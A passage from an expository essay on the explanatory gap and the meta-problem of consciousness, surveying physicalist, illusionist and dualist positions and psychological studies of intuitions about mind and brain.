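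That is probably an accurate report of what people imagine, but a physicalist needn't trust it as a guide to what a duplicate would know. If pain is B, a duplicate that has B has pain, so zombies are impossible. Step 1 describes how things look to someone who hasn't accepted the identity. Papineau's answer has a different weakness. If he can simply deny that identities and their consequences need the kind of explanation Chalmers demands, he could have done so at the beginning, and he wouldn't need phenomenal concepts to answer the zombie argument.

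Balog once argued that a zombie who says "I am conscious" says something true, because its word "conscious" refers to a brain state. She described imaginary "Yogis", who can recognise some of their own brain states without feeling anything, to make it plausible that creatures could refer directly to such states. Chalmers grants that Yogis could exist, but says that a Yogi who entered a new state would learn only that this sort of state is this sort of state. Mary seems to learn much more than that.

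Balog makes a weaker claim in her later article. She concedes that a dualist can accept the same account of phenomenal concepts, and that neither side has a principle the other must accept. Given causal closure, experiments can't settle the dispute either. She even suggests that physicalism and dualism may both be true, as descriptions of one reality in different vocabularies. The dilemma does little to undermine this position. Chalmers himself says that physicalists can reasonably accept a gap between physics and phenomenal concepts, and that his argument doesn't show physicalism to be false. He denies only that the strategy gives them any independent reason to resist the zombie argument.

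Carruthers has the boldest answer, because he accepts Chalmers and Jackson's standard and still thinks there is no gap. He rejects an unstated assumption that scientists must explain a thing under every description of it. For example, "he is holding up five fingers" and "the number of fingers he is holding up is the smallest prime greater than three" describe the same fact. Any fact has infinitely many descriptions, so nobody could explain it under all of them. He thinks it is enough to explain every fact under some suitable description and to answer every question that still needs answering.

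Scientists also change the question when they learn more. Astronomers once asked why the sun moves across the sky, and ended up explaining why it appears to. Carruthers proposes a similar change for pain. He thinks researchers should ask how a physical system can have states that it recognises from the inside, that vary more finely than its words, and that seem private and impossible to describe, rather than how it can have *this*. They should also ask why such a system would always be able to think "all that could be true without *this*". He expects that a theory of how brains represent things could in principle answer these questions, and that its success would be a good reason to think *this* is one of the states it describes.

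Carruthers admits that the astronomers gave up the belief that the sun moves, whereas he doesn't ask anyone to give up the belief that burns hurt. The proposal also requires the state that researchers explain to be the pain itself. Physicists could leave the sensation of heat for others to explain, but researchers explaining pain have nobody to leave the sensation to. His argument does show that a permanent failure to derive "*this* hurts" needn't count against an otherwise complete theory. But somebody who doubts that the theory is about pain will still want a reason to think it is, and Carruthers offers the same kind of inference to the best explanation that identity theorists use.

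### Gaps everywhere

All these physicalists treat experience as an unusual case. Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, thinks it is an ordinary one, because there is a gap even between two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom and a molecule of H2O. Someone could know where the three atoms are, how they are bonded and what they do, and still not know whether there are three things in that place or four, the fourth being a molecule that the atoms compose. Some philosophers deny that composite things exist, and facts about atoms don't refute them. Chemists rely, usually without noticing, on the principle that atoms arranged this way compose a further thing.

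If Schaffer is right, the derivation of water has a problem at its first step, where Chalmers and Jackson treat the move from particles to larger bodies as a mere change of scale. He describes the missing links in terms of grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, as a ball's being scarlet grounds its being red. Sassarini (2021), who criticizes Schaffer in *No Ground to Bridge the Gap*, describes his picture as one in which the same kind of gap separates each level of reality from the less basic ones, and substantive grounding principles bridge all the gaps. On this view, a physicalist can add a principle that certain brain states ground certain experiences, so the explanatory gap is no longer a special reason to doubt physicalism.

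But the two gaps don't seem equally serious. Somebody who denies that there are molecules still agrees about where the atoms are and what they will do, so the dispute looks more like one about how to count things. Somebody who knew all about a burnt man's brain and denied that he was in pain would be wrong about something the man knows.

In "Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap", on the Blog of the APA, Zach Blesi adds that a physicalist who appeals to grounding gives up a defence that identity theorists have. Perhaps nobody needs to explain why a thing is itself, but it makes sense to ask why C-fibre firing grounds pain and not pleasure. Blesi argues that the answer does not seem to lie in the nature of C-fibres. Gideon Rosen imagined a neuroscientist who feels no pain and knows nothing about it, but knows everything about C-fibres and what they do in the body. This neuroscientist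 does not seem to have misunderstood what it is for a C-fibre to fire. So the answer would have to lie in the nature of pain, just as it is in the nature of red that scarlet things are red. But people who attend closely to the pain of a stubbed toe find nothing in it about C-fibres.

Blesi thinks this leaves the physicalist to either leave the gap open or hope that scientists will discover a definition of pain in physical terms, as chemists discovered what jade is. The second option would be an ordinary reduction, and physicalists turned to grounding to avoid that.

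Schaffer could answer that the principles are laws of metaphysics and hold without further reason. Blesi replies that one law covers all sets and another covers all shades of red, while consciousness would need a range of laws for different kinds of experience. This is a fair objection to the laws anyone could write down today. But Chalmers hopes that a few simple psychophysical laws underlie all the pairings of brains with experiences, and Schaffer may hope the same of his principles. A physicalist like Schaffer and a naturalistic dualist would then accept almost the same list of unexplained connections, but disagree about whether those connections could have been different.

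Mehta thinks that gaps occur in some places besides consciousness, but not everywhere. People can ask whether what produces the most pleasure is really good, or whether a system that handles symbols correctly really understands them, and further information doesn't seem to settle either question. He argues that all these gaps arise because the concepts involved are basic. Someone who has the concept of water knows what something would have to do to be water, but a basic concept comes with no such condition. On his view, a concept can be basic even if the thing it refers to isn't, so a gap isn't a sign that experience is fundamental.

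Chalmers considers a similar proposal from Levine and finds it incomplete. Basic concepts can still have a priori connections, such as the one between being red and being coloured, so a concept's being basic doesn't by itself produce a gap. Physicalists would also have to explain in physical terms why the concept of pain is basic, and he thinks his dilemma applies to that explanation too. The other gaps don't help physicalists much, since many philosophers who notice the gap about goodness conclude that goodness isn't a natural property either.

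## Whether the sense of a gap is evidence of one

Most people feel that even a complete account of the brain process B would omit the pain, and the arguments about derivation start from this feeling. Most philosophers, including many physicalists, trace it to our inability to derive pain from physics. Papineau thinks people have the feeling before they consider any such argument, because they are already inclined to think of mind and brain as two things. If he is right, the feeling reflects how people think and may not be evidence about pain.

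### Papineau's diagnosis

Anyone who thinks of pain and brain state B as two things will ask why B produces pain and not a tickle. Papineau considers this a sensible question for a dualist. He thinks physicalists keep asking it because their intuitions are still dualist.

Many physicalists would protest that they accept that pain is B and still feel the gap. Papineau replies that they don't fully believe the identity, and he gives two signs of this. First, they say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it, which is how we talk about two different things, such as fire and smoke. We don't say that H2O gives rise to water. Second, most physicalists find zombies possible at first and reject them only on reflection. Someone who knows that Cicero and Tully were one man finds it absurd that Cicero might have existed without Tully, and a physicalist should find C-fibre firing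 without pain equally absurd.

People's talk of the brain "giving rise to" consciousness is weak evidence of a dualist intuition, because they also say that moving molecules give rise to heat without being dualists about heat. Judgments about zombies are better evidence. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 56 per cent endorsed physicalism about the mind and 36 per cent judged zombies conceivable but impossible.

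However, this needn't show half-hearted belief. Melnyk suggested that people who learn that Cicero is Tully merge two mental files into one, but can't do this for pain and B. This may be because concepts of experience depend on sensory parts of the brain, and scientific concepts on parts that handle language. Papineau objects that people should then also resist identifying redness with a way of reflecting light. Melnyk replies that they do resist it, but attribute the difficulty to the experience of red. If he is right, someone could believe the identity wholeheartedly and still feel a gap.

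Papineau's diagnosis also risks being impossible to refute. If feeling the gap counts as proof that someone doubts the identity, no physicalist who feels it can be a counterexample. A fairer test would ask people separately whether experience is non-physical and whether a full account of the brain would explain it. Chalmers predicts that somewhat more people will doubt that such an account would explain experience than will believe experience is non-physical. If so, some people sense a gap without being dualists, and Papineau would need a different explanation for them.

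### Whether the inclination supports dualism

That people believe something usually counts in its favour, because its truth is often the best explanation of why they believe it. Let I be the fact that people are inclined towards dualism. I supports dualism over physicalism only if

P(I | dualism) > P(I | physicalism)

Papineau argues that people would be just as likely to say that pain is non-physical if physicalism were true as if dualism were true. Most contemporary dualists accept causal closure, so on their view a non-physical pain can't be what makes anyone say this.

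This argument works against epiphenomenalists but not against every opponent of physicalism. Interactionists and Russellian monists both hold that experience helps cause what people say, so they can argue that people sense a difference because there is one. They still have to show that physicalists can't explain that sense equally well.

The sense of a gap may come from culture. Christian theology has long taken dualism for granted, and the philosopher Richard Rorty thought that a community brought up on materialism would find nothing puzzling about mind and brain. Papineau suspects a deeper cause in how people think, so he expects that physicalists will have to live with the intuition, just as people who know that the earth is moving still feel that it is at rest.

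Papineau suggests that the sense of a gap comes from what he calls the antipathetic fallacy. Suppose someone thinks, "The experience of seeing red is activity in this part of the visual cortex." The first half of the thought often brings an image of red to mind and the second half doesn't, so the person may conclude that the second half leaves the experience out. That would be a mistake, because people can refer to a thing without having it present. Pär Sundström objects that "The experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience" should then produce the same sense of a gap, yet nobody finds it hard to accept. Papineau replies that people may quietly imagine red in both halves of that thought. Chalmers finds Papineau's explanation unpromising, because philosophers usually avoid such mistakes easily.

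### What illusionists deny

Papineau thinks people are wrong to regard experience as separate from the brain. Illusionists go further and hold that people are wrong to believe they have felt qualities at all. Chalmers distinguishes two versions. Weak illusionists hold that consciousness exists but lacks some feature it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Strong illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. Keith Frankish, who gave illusionism its name, argues that only the strong version gets rid of the hard problem, and Chalmers agrees. One can ask why brain processes come with experience without assuming that experience is simple or non-physical, so denying those features doesn't remove the problem.

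Strong illusionists accept that when someone touches a hot stove, the nerves fire, the brain registers damage and evaluates it as bad, and the person pulls away and sincerely judges that it hurts horribly. They deny that this judgement is about a real felt quality. Daniel Dennett compares consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. A folder icon helps people use the machine, but there is no folder inside it. Similarly, a simplified picture of the brain's own states could be useful without being accurate. Chalmers complains that the comparison offers little guidance on which mechanism produces the illusion.

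Illusionism changes the five-step argument from the beginning. It holds that if E is a felt quality, there is no E for B to be related to, so the question of whether B and E are one thing or two doesn't arise. On this view, people notice certain states of their own brains and misdescribe them, rather than picking out E as step 4 requires. A physical account then has to presuppose only that people make these judgements, which are the kind of thing a mechanism could explain. The remaining task is to explain why the illusion arises, which Frankish calls the illusion problem.

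The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) takes a related view in *Phenomenal consciousness*. He denies that experiences are identical to brain states and treats sensations as ideas, by which the brain represents what is happening at the sense organs and how the subject feels about it. The text of *Moby Dick* is about a white whale without being white or whale-like, and likewise nothing in the brain need be red when someone sees red.

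He proposes that sensations began as reactions. An early animal wriggled one way in red light and another way when it touched salt. Later animals kept track of what was affecting them by monitoring their own commands for these reactions. Eventually the commands stopped producing movement and went to the brain's map of the body instead. This created a feedback loop, whose activity could settle into a complex, self-sustaining pattern that the animal reads as a sensation.

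Humphrey says the sensation is not an illusion, because it carries correct information about the stimulus. This makes his view less extreme than strong illusionism but leaves it open to Levine's question. Humphrey's loop needs a subject to interpret its activity, as a novel needs a reader, and one can still ask why interpreting it should feel like anything. A strong illusionist can answer that it only seems to feel like something, but Humphrey can't, because he wants to explain phenomenal consciousness rather than deny it.

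### Whether an illusion is itself an experience

Many philosophers think strong illusionism refutes itself. A straight stick looks bent in water, but the experience of its looking bent is real. An illusion of pain would seem to be an experience too, and presumably an unpleasant one. Galen Strawson, a critic of illusionism, calls the denial of consciousness "the most remarkable episode in the whole history of ideas".

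Illusionists reply that an illusion can be a false judgement rather than an experience. Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, thinks this reply succeeds. His example is that people tend to believe they see everything in front of them in full detail, but their visual experience is much less detailed towards the edges. Their mistake is a false belief about their experience, and it doesn't require a further experience. Strong illusionists extend this to all experiences, claiming that people are always wrong when they judge that they have one.

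Chalmers therefore considers the view coherent but false. His argument is short:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

An illusionist might reject premise 2 by saying that people do feel pain, in the sense that their brains register damage and react to it. Chalmers answers that this isn't the sense in which it is obvious that people feel pain. He thinks a consistent strong illusionist should reject premise 1, as Dennett did in a 1978 paper on why nobody can make a computer that feels pain.

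The illusionist can add that the theory predicts that people will find premise 1 obvious. Chalmers grants this, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find the premise obvious. At this point the two sides have no more shared premises to argue from. The illusionist wants a reason to trust the judgement, and the realist, who holds that consciousness is real, thinks the pain is the reason. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) treats people's direct acquaintance with experience as the key to the subject, but says it is unclear how that acquaintance can serve as data for a theory. Until someone explains this, realists can reasonably trust the judgement, but they can't use it to persuade an illusionist.

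### Explaining why people say there is a problem

People say things like "I can't see how pain could be a brain process." Chalmers calls the task of explaining why they say and think this the meta-problem of consciousness. Saying it is behaviour, so in principle scientists can explain it as they explain other behaviour. Chalmers asks for an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness, because one that did would raise the hard problem again. His paper on the meta-problem drew 39 responses in a single journal, according to Closer To Truth. In one of them, *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), Papineau welcomes the new focus but complains that Chalmers later returns to stressing the gap between physical concepts and concepts of experience.

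One promising approach starts from colour. Animals benefit from noticing which surfaces are alike, but their visual systems have no access to the physics of reflection. A visual system can track these similarities by representing surfaces as having simple qualities, such as red and green, whether or not they have them. A brain that monitors its own states has no access to its neurons either, and might represent those states as having simple qualities too. The person would then say that experiences have qualities that no description of neurons captures. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a very simple computer program on similar principles, and some of its reports were similar in structure to human reports about experience.

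But the same reasoning seems to apply to beliefs. People know they believe that Canberra is in Australia without any access to the neurons involved, yet they rarely find this as mysterious as pain. People also accept quite easily that colours are not really in objects, but strongly resist the idea that they do not really feel pain. Chalmers suspects the difference is that people have a sense of being directly acquainted with their experiences, but not with their beliefs. Nobody has yet explained why brains would produce that sense.

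The meta-problem is also a test for theories of consciousness. If a mechanism is the basis of experience, one would expect it to help explain why people talk about experience. Integrated information theory does badly on this test because it implies that a computer simulation could have no integrated information and still make the same reports as a conscious person, so integrated information doesn't seem to be needed to explain the reports. Chalmers doesn't consider this a refutation, but proponents need to answer it.

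### The debunking argument

Suppose scientists solve the meta-problem. Chalmers sets out how an illusionist could use their success:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People make similar arguments about religion. If psychologists can explain belief in gods by human needs and habits of thought, without mentioning any gods, that belief is poor evidence that gods exist. Frankish (2019) asks what could justify remaining confident that consciousness exists once scientists have explained away every intuition about it. He thinks realists could answer only with extravagant metaphysics, such as a separate mental substance.

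The realist's best answer is that an explanation can leave out the word for a thing without being independent of that thing. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles, light and neurons, and never use the word "table". The belief would still be supported, because those particles make up the table and the table helps cause the belief.

Identity theorists can use this answer most easily. If pain is brain state B, an explanation of pain reports that mentions B already mentions pain. Russellian monists can say that experience underlies the physical processes in the explanation. Dualists who accept causal closure have more trouble, because on their view experience plays no part in producing the reports.

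Chalmers replies on behalf of epiphenomenalists that people know their experiences directly, not through the effects of those experiences. He admits that this leaves an uncomfortable coincidence. If the brain would have produced the same statements about consciousness without any consciousness, it seems lucky that the statements are true. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mocks the idea that Chalmers's papers are right only "by a separate and additional miracle". A dualist can say that psychophysical laws guarantee that the statements match experience, but then it seems lucky that those laws hold. Chalmers therefore favours views on which consciousness itself carries out the processes that lead people to talk about it. He thinks that neither realists nor illusionists have yet given a satisfying answer to the charge of absurdity.

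Levine's claim is more modest than dualism, and harder to debunk. He says only that no physical account makes clear why pain feels as it does, and people can check this by examining the accounts. Explaining why people sense a gap would not supply the missing explanation, just as explaining why a mathematician doubts a proof does not repair a missing step in it. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues more generally that work on the meta-problem will probably not make the hard problem easier. An illusionist would answer that the demand for a further explanation is part of the illusion. To support this, the illusionist has to show that there is no feeling to explain, which a causal account of the demand can't do alone.

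### What people think science cannot explain

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions, but psychologists have begun to study other people's. In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017) ran six studies of 122 to 317 people each, the first five with online workers and the last with undergraduates. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that science could one day fully explain each of 46 mental phenomena (92 in the last two studies), such as falling in love, having headaches and reaching for objects. They also rated how uncomfortable that idea made them.

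In the first study, the best predictor of doubt was whether a phenomenon involved an experience that only the person having it could know. People were also more doubtful about things that seemed unique to humans or under conscious control. How complex a phenomenon seemed made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that consciousness seems hard to explain only because brains are complicated.

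The second study separated three things that the first had combined. Some participants rated whether only the person concerned could truly know about the phenomenon, others whether the person could know of it by looking inward, and others whether it came with a feeling of what it is like. Privacy was the strongest predictor. The feeling added nothing significant once the other two were taken into account, although the three ratings were so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. People may doubt that science can explain love mainly because they think outsiders can't observe it, rather than because of how it feels. Levine's gap is about feeling, so it would remain even if a scanner let other people observe every pain.

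Participants weren't especially pessimistic, either. In the last two studies, their average ratings for whether science could explain the phenomena were 4.76 and 4.83, somewhat above the neutral point of 4. These results concern people's beliefs about what science can explain, not what it can explain. Mad in America's *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2017) quotes an article on the studies that makes the same point.

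### Intuitive dualism and Mary

Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, tested people's reactions to Mary, the scientist who knows all about colour vision but has never seen colour. Berent explains these reactions by combining two biases that psychologists have found in many people. One is intuitive dualism, an unspoken tendency to think of the mind, and knowledge especially, as separate from the body. The other is essentialism, the belief that living things have a hidden essence, which people tend to locate in the body. Berent reasons that seeing seems bodily because people see with their eyes, so Mary's first sight of red seems to change who she is in a way that learning a fact doesn't.

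The analyses of the five online experiments included 25, 57, 29, 56 and 28 people. In the second experiment, one group read about Mary and another about Susan, a painter with a perfect feel for colour who takes a course in colour science. Participants rated how transformative the new experience was and whether it would show up in a brain scan. Those who read about Mary thought her first sight of a red rose was transformative and would show up in a scan. Those who read about Susan were not convinced that her new knowledge was transformative or would show up in a scan. The more transformative participants considered Mary's experience, the more they expected a scan to show it (r = 0.48).

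In the third experiment, Mary saw the rose either clearly or in a flash too brief for her to notice. Participants thought the conscious experience was more transformative and more likely to show up in her brain. In the fourth, participants also judged that traits related to knowledge were more likely than other mental traits to survive in the afterlife and less likely to appear in an exact copy of someone's body. The fifth compared humans with artificial intelligence, and participants considered a first experience of colour transformative only for the human.

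Berent takes the results to challenge Chalmers. She reasons that if people found Mary's experience significant because it seemed non-physical, they shouldn't expect it to show up in the brain. But a naturalistic dualist would expect it to show up there, since on that view psychophysical laws tie each experience to a brain state. Someone can expect a change in Mary's brain when she sees red and still wonder why the change comes with that experience. Berent acknowledges that her predictions for the dualist go beyond what Chalmers says, and they seem to be the weakest part of the study.

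The fourth experiment raises a problem for Papineau too. The psychologist Paul Bloom had proposed that people are natural dualists because they use one mental system to think about minds and another to think about physical objects. Papineau objected that this would make ordinary beliefs seem non-physical, even those that don't feel like anything, and he assumed they don't. Berent's participants apparently did treat knowledge as less bodily than other traits, which weakens his objection. But her results also suggest that intuitive dualism is not the source of the hard problem, because people are most dualist about knowledge, while the hard problem is most striking for pain and colour.

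Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, argues that intuitions about consciousness can't be trusted because they change with the case. Consciousness seems non-physical when people think about zombies and physical when they think about Mary. These reactions conflict less than they seem to, since a dualist can hold that experiences always come with brain changes in the actual world but that one could have occurred without the other. Berent's more modest conclusion, that the intuitions have partly psychological causes, is better supported.

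### Two routes to a judgement about consciousness

Fiala, Arico and Nichols have a different explanation, which Chalmers mentions briefly. They suggest that people judge whether something is conscious in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. The sense of a problem may arise when the two disagree. For example, someone who sees a friend wince may immediately feel sure that the friend is in pain, but not feel this when reading a description of the friend's neurons, and so might conclude that the description leaves out the pain.

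Chalmers is sceptical of this proposal. It fits the way people react to other people and to brains, but it is less clear why it would apply to one's own pain, which nobody has to infer from behaviour. Studies of how people attribute experiences also suggest that people may not treat consciousness as one thing. Sytsma and Machery found that ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain, and concluded that they lack the philosophers' general idea of phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers thinks the difference arises because "see" more easily suggests a function, and "pain" a feeling.

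None of these studies was designed to test whether experience is physical, and Berent says hers can't show what consciousness is or whether strong illusionism is true. A belief can have a psychological cause and still be true. A child may fear a hot stove because of an inborn fear of fire, but the stove will still burn the child. Showing that people believe in a gap because of a bias would remove any support the belief gets from being widespread, but someone would still have to explain the child's pain or show that there is nothing left to explain.
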